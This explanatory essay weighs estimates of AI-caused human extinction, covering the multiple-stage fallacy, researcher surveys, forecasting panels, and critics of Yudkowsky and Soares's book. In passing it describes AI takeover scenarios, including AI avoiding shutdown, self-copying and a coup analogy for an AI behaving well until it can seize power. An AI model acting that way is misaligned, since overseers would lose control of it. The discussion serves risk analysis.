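However, the requirement depends on the number of steps, which is chosen by the person listing them. The book's case rests on three main claims, and someone who gives each about 96.5% can be 90% sure of all three. If a critic splits the same case into ten stages, reaching 90% requires giving each stage 99%. Giving each 96.5% would produce a total of 70%. People should give each step a higher probability as the steps get smaller, but they may not do this reliably.

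### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia-style entry on Arbital, describes someone who lists many stages leading to an outcome, assigns a probability to each, and multiplies them to get a small number. The worry is that this method could make almost any event seem unlikely, including events that go on to happen.

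The standard example is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of August 2015, in which he gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to get through: an early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, a winnowing of the candidates, the accumulation of delegates and an endgame at the party convention. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

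By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six steps. On Silver's figures, Trump had a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) of passing the last two. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, gave him 75%.

Yudkowsky finds three mistakes in this kind of reasoning. First, people don't raise the probabilities of later stages enough when they imagine the earlier ones succeeding. Second, they forget that there may be other routes to the outcome, which would make some stages optional. Trump, for example, won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, so the sixth stage never happened. Third, people tend to choose middling probabilities, so a sceptic who wants a low total can make it as small as they like by adding stages.

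A simple model shows how much the failure to update can matter. Suppose that in August 2015 there was a 20% chance that Trump was an exceptional campaigner, with a 90% chance at every stage, and an 80% chance that he was an ordinary one, with a 40% chance at every stage. These numbers are illustrative. His chance at the opening stage is then

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50,

exactly as Silver had it. But an ordinary candidate would pass four stages only about 2.6% of the time, while an exceptional one would do it 66% of the time. Anyone who saw Trump pass four should therefore have become about 86% sure that he was exceptional, and should have given him a 72% chance of passing the last two. That is close to what the markets said. The chance of his passing all six, judged from the start, was 11%, about seven times Silver's figure.

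Even 11% is low, and Arbital accepts that Silver may have been right to give Trump poor odds in advance. An event with a 2% chance sometimes happens, so one surprising nomination can't show that the forecast was unreasonable. But Silver later wrote that his team hadn't just been unlucky but had "made a big mistake", Grindley reports in *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right*. Grindley adds that Silver had not based his dismissal of Trump on the numbers, so the error may have come as much from poor inputs as from the six stages.

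Yudkowsky says he has never used this style of reasoning and thinks nobody should, because even Silver went wrong with it.

### Whether the low estimates commit it

Soares suspected that Carlsmith's 5% was mostly an example of the fallacy. He argued that if a person tries to look reasonably uncertain about every step, their answer will drift towards what they would get by giving each step a 50% chance. That would be about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and 5% falls between the two.

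Carlsmith had anticipated the complaint. In an appendix he reduced the six premises to three, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't work these figures out afresh, so the match is not strong evidence that the number of steps hadn't driven his answer. He says he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to make his probabilities consistent across the versions, and he doesn't claim that the exercise does much to remove the bias.

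Soares's own numbers demonstrate the problem better. On the three-premise version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. He then predicted that his total would be lower with six premises, tried it and got the 69% in the table. Splitting the argument into more premises lowered his total by eight percentage points, even though he was thinking about the fallacy at the time. He said he would raise his later figures if he thought about them for longer.

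Harms accuses Bentham's Bulldog of all three mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the charge and answered it in a footnote. He wrote that his steps were already conditional, since each assumed that the earlier safeguards had failed, and that even so he didn't think catastrophe was close to guaranteed. He thinks Silver's case was different because a candidate who has passed three stages will very probably pass the rest.

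This is a fair reply to a careless version of the charge. But a person can say they are conditioning on something without changing their estimates enough, and the 2.6% may be an example. Bentham's Bulldog gives ordinary training a 70% chance of producing a safe AI, then gives better methods the same 70% chance if ordinary training fails. That failure would be some evidence that alignment is hard, which should lower the chance for every other method. He may have started with a higher figure for better methods and lowered it for this reason, but we can't tell from the numbers.

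If he updated more strongly after each failure, he might give the last three safeguards a 60%, 70% and 95% chance of failing (again, illustrative figures). His total would then rise from 2.6% to about 11%, with his first two steps unchanged.

Harms is especially critical of his remark that many of the steps look uncertain if we take "the outside view" on each one. An outside view is a judgement based on how similar cases usually turn out, with little attention to the details of this one. Harms answers with an example in which the same approach makes extinction look likely. To survive superintelligence for a hundred years, humanity has to survive it in 2026, then in 2027, and so on. Someone who knows nothing about 2093 might say that a 99% chance of surviving that year sounds reasonable. Using that figure for all hundred years gives a 63% chance that everyone dies. The example shows that modest-sounding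 figures for each step can produce an alarming total as easily as a comforting one.

Harms also lists ways disaster could happen that the five steps leave out. People could use an obedient AI to make a biological weapon. A single rogue AI could hold humanity hostage even if nearly all the others were aligned, and machines that outcompete people could gradually displace them. There may also be ways that nobody has thought of. If the two figures don't overlap, adding the separate 8% for misuse would bring the total to about 11%, roughly the same increase as in the example of stronger updating. Most of the book is about whether AIs will turn on people of their own accord, and misuse matters less to that dispute.

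Two of the five steps were also unclear. Harms had to ask whether "we might never build it" referred to this century, and learned that it meant any time until the very distant future. He first took the step about ordinary training to mean only training on people's ratings of an AI's answers. Another reader suggested that Bentham's Bulldog meant ordinary alignment methods in general, and Harms checked and corrected himself. If a careful critic can misunderstand these steps, people who compare their estimates step by step may often be estimating different things.

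These criticisms can't raise the estimate from 2.6% to near-certainty. Even if the last three safeguards were sure to fail, the first two steps would limit the total to 0.90 × 0.30, or 27%. A person who gives ordinary training a 70% chance of working can't be nearly certain of catastrophe from misaligned AI, however well they update their estimates for the later steps. To bring the total near certainty, Harms has to persuade Bentham's Bulldog that ordinary training will almost certainly fail, and pointing out the multiple-stage fallacy doesn't show that it will.

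### Forgetting to multiply

Bentham's Bulldog points out that errors are possible in both directions. People also judge detailed stories to be more likely than their parts allow, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Carlsmith gives the example of a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone assessing that prediction ought to break it into parts and multiply the probabilities. He also warns that using fewer steps isn't always safer, because a short argument can depend on many separate claims without listing them.

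The blogger Jeff Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) after Yudkowsky called his work an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work for him. He said that his steps were already conditional, and that he knew of no other route to revival likely enough to make a difference. He had also decided in advance what probability would make him sign up, and wasn't looking for a low answer.

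Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine several surprising things having happened and to absorb what they would imply, which he considers a reason to take such estimates less seriously. His first attempt also had a version of the problem with too many stages. He included so many "other" categories that he gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing for miscellaneous reasons.

He noted that Yudkowsky had offered only two examples of the method going wrong, and gave one where it works well. Businesses estimate how many people will get through each stage on the way to a goal such as a sale, and multiply the estimates. The result isn't perfect but is much better than a single guess at the total. The example is a good reply to the advice never to reason in stages, but it gives less support to the estimates for AI, because nobody can count how often humanity survives a superintelligence the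 way a business can count the people who get through each stage.

Carlsmith's answer to the fallacy is to look for whatever makes the steps correlated and treat it as a separate premise. In Trump's case, that would be whether he was a really effective campaigner. For AI, Carlsmith suggests very fast progress, general incompetence among governments and companies, or the possibility that "Eliezer is right about stuff". He doesn't think everything is correlated. For instance, the difficulty of alignment seems to have little to do with how soon powerful AI arrives or how sensibly people respond to it.

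The last of his suggestions can make a large difference. Imagine someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that Soares's six figures are the right ones and an 80% chance that Carlsmith's are. If they average the two men's probabilities for each premise and multiply the averages, they get about 10%. But this makes the same mistake as Silver. Each time a premise came true, they ought to become more confident that Soares was right, and so raise their estimates for the premises that remain. They can avoid the mistake by averaging the totals:

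0.20 × 0.69 + 0.80 × 0.05 ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

About 14 of those 18 percentage points come from the one-in-five chance that Soares is right. Changing that chance to one in ten would lower the estimate to about 12%, and changing it to one in two would raise it to 37%. This person's estimate depends more on how far they trust Soares's view as a whole than on most adjustments to any one of Carlsmith's premises.

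## What surveys and forecasting panels estimate

Yudkowsky and Soares are near the high end of a very wide range of opinion. In surveys of large groups of AI researchers or forecasters, the typical estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe ranges from well under 1% to about 10%, depending on the group, the date and the event. People who work on reducing the risk tend to give higher estimates, though usually still far from near-certainty. No large survey has included the book's exact question, so these figures need interpretation before they can be used as evidence for or against its claim.

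### What AI researchers answered

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to its methods *FAQ*, in 2023 it wrote to everyone who had published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals and whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% (2,778 people) took part.

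One question in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked how likely it was that future AI progress would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. Kestin and Soares report that 1,321 people answered this version, and that their median estimate was 5% and their mean 16.2%.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures. If nine people say 5% and one says 100%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14.5%. News reports sometimes confuse the two, as IFLScience did when it called the 5% a mean.

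AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that 2,052 of the 19,874 people invited replied, or 10%. AI Impacts then removed those it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The median answer to the general question was now 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined the 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, the mean was 18.2%. Of these answers, 51% gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

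Those totals limit how many respondents could have been nearly certain of disaster. Suppose a share *x* of them answered 95% or more. Even if everyone else gave the lowest answer consistent with the published shares, the mean would be

0.95*x* + 0.25 × (0.26 − *x*) + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.70*x*.

For this to stay within 18.2%, *x* can't be more than about 13%. The real share is probably much smaller, since many people must have given answers above the minimum.

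The 51% figure gives some support to Soares's claim that putting the risk at 10% or more is now a mainstream view among AI researchers. But it is a bare majority, and the question also covered permanent disempowerment and didn't mention superintelligence.

The results were also out of date when they came out, because the respondents had seen none of the AI systems released in 2025 or 2026. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts looks for names.

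### How wording moves the answers

In 2023, AI Impacts randomly gave each survey respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. One was general and set no deadline, another asked about the next hundred years, and the third asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

The median was 5% for the general version and the one with a deadline, but 10% for the version about control. This is odd, because losing control of AI is only one way that future AI advances could cause extinction, and a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. The groups were random, so their opinions should have been similar on average. Mentioning a particular cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

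The difference is smaller than the medians make it look. Many people choose round numbers such as exactly 5% or exactly 10%, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more rises only from 49% to 51%. In the passage quoted by IFLScience, the researchers say that between 41.2% and 51.4% of people gave more than a 10% chance, depending on the version. That difference of about ten percentage points is real, but it doesn't mean that concern doubled.

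The same thing may have happened between surveys. The median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

Everyone in the 2023 survey also answered a question that assumed AI outperforms people at every task. Respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, and the median for the worst, "extremely bad", was 5%. The question covered AI built with any methods at any time.

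Wording has an even larger effect on dates. In the fourth survey, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about machines being able to automate every occupation, the answer was 2098. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. Many of these researchers evidently had no settled view of the future, and there is no reason to expect their answers about extinction to be much steadier.

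People use the figure of 10% for very different events, though it appears so often that it can look like a consensus. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 international experts, some of whom had volunteered through a public form. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that they gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years if nobody adds more safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a computer failure that caused losses that large would have counted even if it killed nobody.

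*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the general AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models learned from text that people wrote, probably including articles about these surveys, so their agreement with the researchers isn't independent evidence.

### Experts and superforecasters

Most AI researchers have no record of successful forecasting, so the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, also asks superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in scored forecasting tournaments. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presents the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 80 experts on various threats to humanity and 89 superforecasters.

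Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and the chance that it would cause extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Both figures are much lower than the same groups' estimates for a catastrophe, which were 12% and about 2%. Most participants apparently thought that an AI disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people would still leave survivors. But their estimates of the extinction risk varied widely, with the middle 90% running from less than one in a million to 37%.

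In 2026 the institute put a nearly identical question about catastrophe to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project that started with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The panel answered between 19 May and 10 June. The 2026 medians come from Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

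| Median chance that AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

AI improved greatly between the two rounds, but the superforecasters' estimate for 2100 hardly changed. Their estimate for 2030 rose tenfold, but only to one in a thousand. The experts' estimates for 2050 and 2100 fell by more than half. This doesn't show that anyone became less worried, because the two groups of experts contained different people. The 2026 group also included economists and policy specialists as well as people who work on AI.

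The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which sets out the main results from 2026, gives no estimate for extinction. It does show that superforecasters take the risks of AI seriously. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, while the experts gave 62%. However, the superforecasters were less inclined than the experts to expect a disaster that killed a large part of humanity.

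In the same round, the institute asked panellists to suppose that AI progress up to 2030 was either slow or rapid. In the slow case, AI was still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid case it could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow case and 10% in the rapid one.

The 10% for rapid progress is probably the closest any large panel has come to estimating the book's thesis, because developers who built such an AI by 2030 would very likely use something like today's methods. The death of at least a tenth of humanity is also a broader event than extinction, so someone who gives it 10% can't consistently give extinction more than that. The comparison isn't exact, because an AI that matches the best humans may fall well short of superintelligence. In their written explanations, some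 panellists also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed that many people.

### Eight weeks of argument

The 2022 tournament left a large gap between the experts' estimates and the superforecasters'. To find out why, the institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to examine their disagreement together for eight weeks. All of the worried participants were experts. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts.

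The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which either fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year. A takeover that left billions of people alive and prosperous wouldn't count, so the 20% is closer to an estimate of extinction than most estimates of existential catastrophe are.

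Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find AI able to copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

A large part of the disagreement was about timing. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Someone who expects that to take more than four centuries will naturally give a low chance of catastrophe by 2100, whatever they expect afterwards. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included major falls in population or very low well-being, the medians were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and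 30% for the sceptics.

A member of the team later said that a question about superintelligence was among those they most wished they had asked. Because the team did not ask one, a sceptic's 0.12% is not an estimate of the book's claim.

### Forecasters have expected slower progress

The Forecasting Research Institute said in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent test results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A later round of questions provided an example involving METR, which tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the longest software tasks that an AI can complete 80% of the time. In April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours.

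The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's model Mythos, just short of both forecasts with more than seven months of the year left.

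This is a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner than these panels do, and so to raise their estimates of overall risk. A forecaster who puts the chance of superintelligence by 2100 at 50%, and the chance of extinction if it arrives at 10%, has an overall estimate of 5%. If they decide superintelligence is likely to come sooner and raise the 50% to 90%, their overall estimate becomes 9%. But the book's thesis is only about the chance of extinction if superintelligence arrives, which they still put at 10%.

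Faster progress might also increase the conditional risk, since people would have less time to learn how to control AI. Panellists on both sides agreed that speed makes AI more dangerous. But a forecaster who was wrong about test scores could still be right about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. The errors so far cast some doubt on the panels' judgement about AI without supporting any particular extinction estimate, least of all one near 100%.

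### Estimates by well-known people

Public debate relies less on surveys than on estimates that prominent people have given in interviews or online. Yudkowsky dislikes these estimates, partly because the speakers are often describing different events.

Hubinger's figure comes from a post on X. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly quotes it as a risk "within the next decade", but its summary says "this decade", which would end the period about six years earlier. Smartmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* traces the estimates by Nanda and Geoffrey Irving to interviews published by the non-profit Palisade Research. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave his estimate to the BBC.

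| Person | Estimate | Event | Deadline | Date and origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99% | Existential catastrophe | None reported | By early 2025, cited in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | None reported | 2026, Palisade Research interview |
| Yoshua Bengio, machine learning researcher | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None reported | 2023, quoted by Scher and colleagues |
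| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Disaster "on the scale of human civilization" | None reported | 2023, quoted by Scher and colleagues |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction | Ten years | September 2026, post on X |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction | None reported | September 2026, Palisade Research interview |
| Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist | 10% | Extinction | Possibly ten years | 2026, BBC interview |
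| Yann LeCun, machine learning researcher | Effectively zero | Existential catastrophe | None reported | By early 2025, cited in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* |

Some of these estimates are less definite than they appear. Hinton said that 10% "doesn't seem unreasonable to me", which is weaker than presenting it as his own calculation. Nanda gave only a minimum and has declined to give a p(doom). The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that he called even 10% "ridiculously high".

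Others give no number. Christiano, who published detailed estimates in 2023, spoke in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of losing control catastrophically and irreversibly "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large group of experts led by Bengio, describes wide disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of AI and doesn't settle on a probability.

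The table is a poor guide to what experts as a whole believe. Journalists are more likely to ask people who have something alarming to say, and to print their answers. Palisade Research says it approached people through its own contacts and that its interviewees aren't representative. By the time of the Czech report, it had published 12 of the 22 interviews it had filmed.

### From an overall estimate to a conditional one

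The surveys differ from the book's thesis in the event they ask about, the deadline and what they assume about AI.

| Source | Event | Deadline | Assumption about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The book | Everyone dies | None | Superintelligence built with methods and understanding like today's |
| AI Impacts, general question | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | None | None |
| AI Impacts, question on outcomes | "Extremely bad", such as extinction | None | AI better and cheaper than people at every task |
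| 2022 tournament | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | None |
| Eight-week project | Extinction or near-permanent collapse | 2100 | None |
| 2026 panel, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030 |

To convert an overall estimate into a conditional one, divide it by the chance that superintelligence arrives before the deadline. Someone who gives a 5% chance of extinction by 2100, and a 50% chance that superintelligence exists by then, has a conditional estimate of

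0.05 ÷ 0.50 = 0.10, or 10%.

This calculation assumes that all the risk comes from superintelligence. If one of the five percentage points comes from other dangers, such as a terrorist using a weaker AI to design a virus, the answer falls to 0.04 ÷ 0.50, or 8%.

The result depends heavily on how likely the person thinks superintelligence is.

| Chance of superintelligence by the deadline | Conditional risk if the overall risk is 5% |
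|---|---|
| 80% | about 6% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5.3% | about 95% |

Someone with a low overall estimate could therefore still agree completely with Yudkowsky and Soares, but only if they were almost sure that superintelligence won't arrive within the period the estimate covers. The 2026 panel doesn't seem to be that sure. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. The Forecasting Research Institute defined this as affordable AI that outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals at nearly every non-physical task in their jobs. Such an AI isn't necessarily superintelligent, but it would be surprising if many panellists expected it this century and gave superintelligence only a 5% chance.

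Dividing one probability by another gives a reliable conditional risk only when both estimates come from the same person and concern the same deadline. Dividing the panel's median of 5% for catastrophe by its median of 80% for general intelligence gives 6%, but the two medians may come from different people, and neither concerns the event the book describes.

The clause about today's methods also affects the comparison. Suppose the person with the 5% estimate thinks there is a 20% chance that someone builds superintelligence with methods like today's by 2100, and a 30% chance that people first build it later with much better and perfectly safe methods. All of the 5% then comes from the first possibility, and the conditional risk becomes 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25%. Few surveys include questions about methods. The gap between survey respondents and the book is probably smaller than comparing 5% with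 95% suggests, though it is still very wide.

### Who answers, and what they know

AI Impacts has a good reply to the common suspicion that people who fear AI are more likely to fill in its surveys. In 2023 it asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, and only 10.3% called the subject a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who have thought so little about a subject are unlikely to have joined a survey to raise the alarm about it.

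AI Impacts also found little sign that sceptics gave up partway through, since about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. But it found that some groups were less likely to take part, including women, who tended to expect less extreme outcomes, and people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates, who tended to expect more risk. These biases partly offset each other. However, nine out of ten people didn't reply to the fourth survey, and nobody knows what most of them would have said.

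If people who had barely considered the subject give the same median as everyone else, the figure doesn't seem to depend much on knowing the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Someone can be excellent at training neural networks without ever having considered why a trained AI might resist being switched off. AI Impacts says the forecasts are rough and probably not very reliable. It also discusses the worry that people unused to probabilities may write 5% for something they consider far less likely.

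People who have studied the arguments usually give higher numbers. In February 2026, before a summit on existential risk, 59 leaders and thinkers from that field and from AI safety estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The audience at Soares's Harvard talk averaged 50.5% before he spoke. But these groups' estimates are even harder to interpret than those of a random sample of researchers, because people who think the risk is high are more likely to work on it or attend a talk about it. Their higher estimates could come from what they learned or from whatever drew them to the subject.

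Selection also works in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their field's potential. People who think AI research will probably kill everyone might well choose a different career.

Surveys are good evidence of opinion, and they show that some people who work in AI take extinction seriously but that most researchers do not think it nearly certain. They are much weaker evidence on whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right, because most respondents answered in a few minutes and few explained what they expected to happen. Giving people more time may not be enough to fix this. The 22 participants in the institute's project had eight weeks and the best arguments from both sides, and the worried group's final estimate was still more than 160 times the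 sceptics'.

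## The charge of overconfidence from people who share the concern

Many people who work on the danger of AI takeover think Yudkowsky and Soares are far too sure that everyone would die. These critics know the arguments much better than most survey respondents do, and several recommend the book anyway.

These critics make two charges. The first is that the claim is false or stronger than the evidence allows, and the second is that the book fails to make the case for it. Nanda, who puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more, makes the first charge. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident, but he doesn't accuse them of any great epistemic fault. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk, makes both charges. In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she wrote that the book doesn't present a strong case for its conclusions, and that she would think so even if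 she agreed with all of them.

### Shlegeris and the missing premise

In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris isn't persuaded of the book's thesis, but he calls its first two parts the best explanation for a general audience of why AI might turn out misaligned. He would happily recommend the book, though he might tell people to skip the third part, which is about what to do.

He objects that the book switches between two versions of its claim. The first is that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with techniques like today's, and he is quite sympathetic to that. The second is that everyone would die if anyone built it, whatever techniques were used. Yudkowsky and Soares need another premise to get from the first to the second.

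Shlegeris thinks Yudkowsky and Soares could argue for near-certain extinction from either of two premises. The first is that superintelligence will arrive in a world much like the present one. He used to argue this way, but he doesn't think they do, because they take no position on when superintelligence will come. The second is that the world may change a great deal first, with decades more experience and much stronger AI to work with, but that none of this will affect the outcome. He thinks they rely on this premise and barely defend it. He rejects it because he expects the years before superintelligence to bring many chances to reduce the risk.

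So Shlegeris disagrees mainly with a broader claim than the one in the book's more careful passages. He has doubts about the narrower claim too. He finds the arguments that an AI would have terrible goals and conspire against people much stronger for an immensely intelligent AI than for one that is only just superhuman, and he isn't sure that a takeover would kill everyone.

He also sets out a weaker claim that he would fully support. He writes that it is unclear whether humanity will survive, and that none of the reasons for hope is conclusive. Many of them require every company with a dangerous model to apply safety measures competently. He thinks developers should show that extinction is extremely unlikely, and that they are not on track to do so. One commenter told him that the possibility of ending up okay by accident did not excuse a foolish plan. Shlegeris answered that "we might be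 okay" is a valid objection to the claim that AI will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, though not to the claim that it might.

Another commenter thought the careful version was plainly true, and that superintelligence built with methods known today is almost guaranteed to cause an existential catastrophe. If things go well, this person expects the reason to be that people slowed down a lot, even if they also had plenty of help from AI. Both views allow that weaker AIs might help people find better methods before anyone builds superintelligence, but they differ over how likely that is.

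### Other friendly critics

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the book a very positive review and then collected other people's reactions in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He agrees that Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident, but he calls this a reasonable mistake and thinks their standards of reasoning are higher than those of most of their critics. He also says the book's arguments don't depend on the extra confidence. That is true of its case against building superintelligence, which requires only a large risk, but not of its title.

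Scott Alexander recommends the book too, although Collier reports that he is much less certain of its main premise. Alexander objected to part of its takeover story, in which a company finds a way to run its AI in parallel on a huge scale and the AI rapidly becomes more capable. Shlegeris finds this rapid gain believable, but he expects a real company to increase the scale in steps, if only for practical reasons. He adds that things would probably still end badly for a company as careless as he expects.

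The reviewer Nostream puts the risk at 10–20% and lists several ways the real situation may differ from the book's picture. Nostream thinks any one of them would be enough to lower the risk that far. Mowshowitz replies that breaking one dangerous chain of events doesn't make people safe if there are others. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a single flaw in the book's story is enough to make people safe, but it doesn't show that the remaining chains make extinction nearly certain.

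People who give very low estimates are also making a confident claim. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% thinks the odds of avoiding it are 49 to 1, which is as lopsided as the view of someone who says 98%. Bentham's Bulldog, at 2.6%, is nearly as confident, though his figure doesn't assume that anyone builds superintelligence. This objection is much weaker against critics who say 20% or 40%, and they disagree with the book almost as much.

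### Collier on sudden jumps

In *More Was Possible*, Collier counts herself among the people who seriously worry about superintelligent AI, and gives no probability of her own. She rejects what she calls "the absolute certainty of AI doom" and the claim that every attempt to prevent it must fail. She thinks both depend on a sudden leap from AI that people can handle to AI that they can't. If progress is continuous, even if it's fast, she argues, people will learn from systems quite like the dangerous ones and will have more than one chance to get things right. By her count, the book has two sentences on whether progress will be continuous, both in its introduction.

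She also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of using evidence only when it suits them. They argue that AI will have strange goals because developers grow it instead of designing it, yet Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he assumed that people would design it. They cite Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot persona that tried to break up Kevin Roose's marriage, but don't mention that companies have since made such open hostility very rare in products with hundreds of millions of users.

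This part of her review gives good reason to doubt how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. If someone would draw the same conclusion from either of two opposite facts, neither fact supports it. Yudkowsky and Soares could say that the conclusion comes from the nature of superintelligence and that the chatbots only illustrate it. In that case the examples shouldn't make anybody more confident, and the general argument alone has to justify the near-certainty. Collier thinks Yudkowsky's old blog posts make that argument better than the book does.

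Yudkowsky told her that his case doesn't depend on a sudden leap, and Mowshowitz points out that the AI in the book's own story doesn't rapidly improve itself. Rob Bensinger of MIRI asks readers to imagine a ruler who gives his general one new soldier a day and takes comfort from how slowly the army is growing. There will still be a first day on which a coup would succeed, and the general's good behaviour before that day may be weak evidence of what he will do after it.

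The comparison shows that slow progress doesn't remove the first real test, but not that the earlier tests are worthless. A ruler who has watched the general closely for ten years, and has seen him turn down smaller chances to grab power, knows more than one who appointed him yesterday. To be nearly certain of a coup, the ruler would need reason to think that those years had revealed almost nothing. Collier told Harms that the real question was whether gradual progress gives people more than one shot, and that his argument assumed the answer.

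Bensinger also notes that Christiano, probably the person who did most to popularise the idea of smooth progress, gave a 30% chance to a sudden leap in 2018. In 2022 Christiano said he might raise that to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI and mathematics, and he did lose. But even a 50% chance of a leap is far from enough. Suppose, for illustration, that extinction is 95% likely after a leap and 30% likely after gradual progress. The overall figure is

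0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

An estimate close to 95% requires believing that gradual progress is nearly as deadly as sudden progress. Bensinger believes this, and compares the two to driving off a 200-foot cliff and a 2,000-foot one.

### MacAskill's review and Bensinger's reply

In September 2025 William MacAskill published a short review on X. He praised Yudkowsky and Soares for saying plainly what they believe. He wrote that "the risk of misaligned AI takeover is enormously important". He was disappointed because he had expected better arguments for taking that risk seriously.

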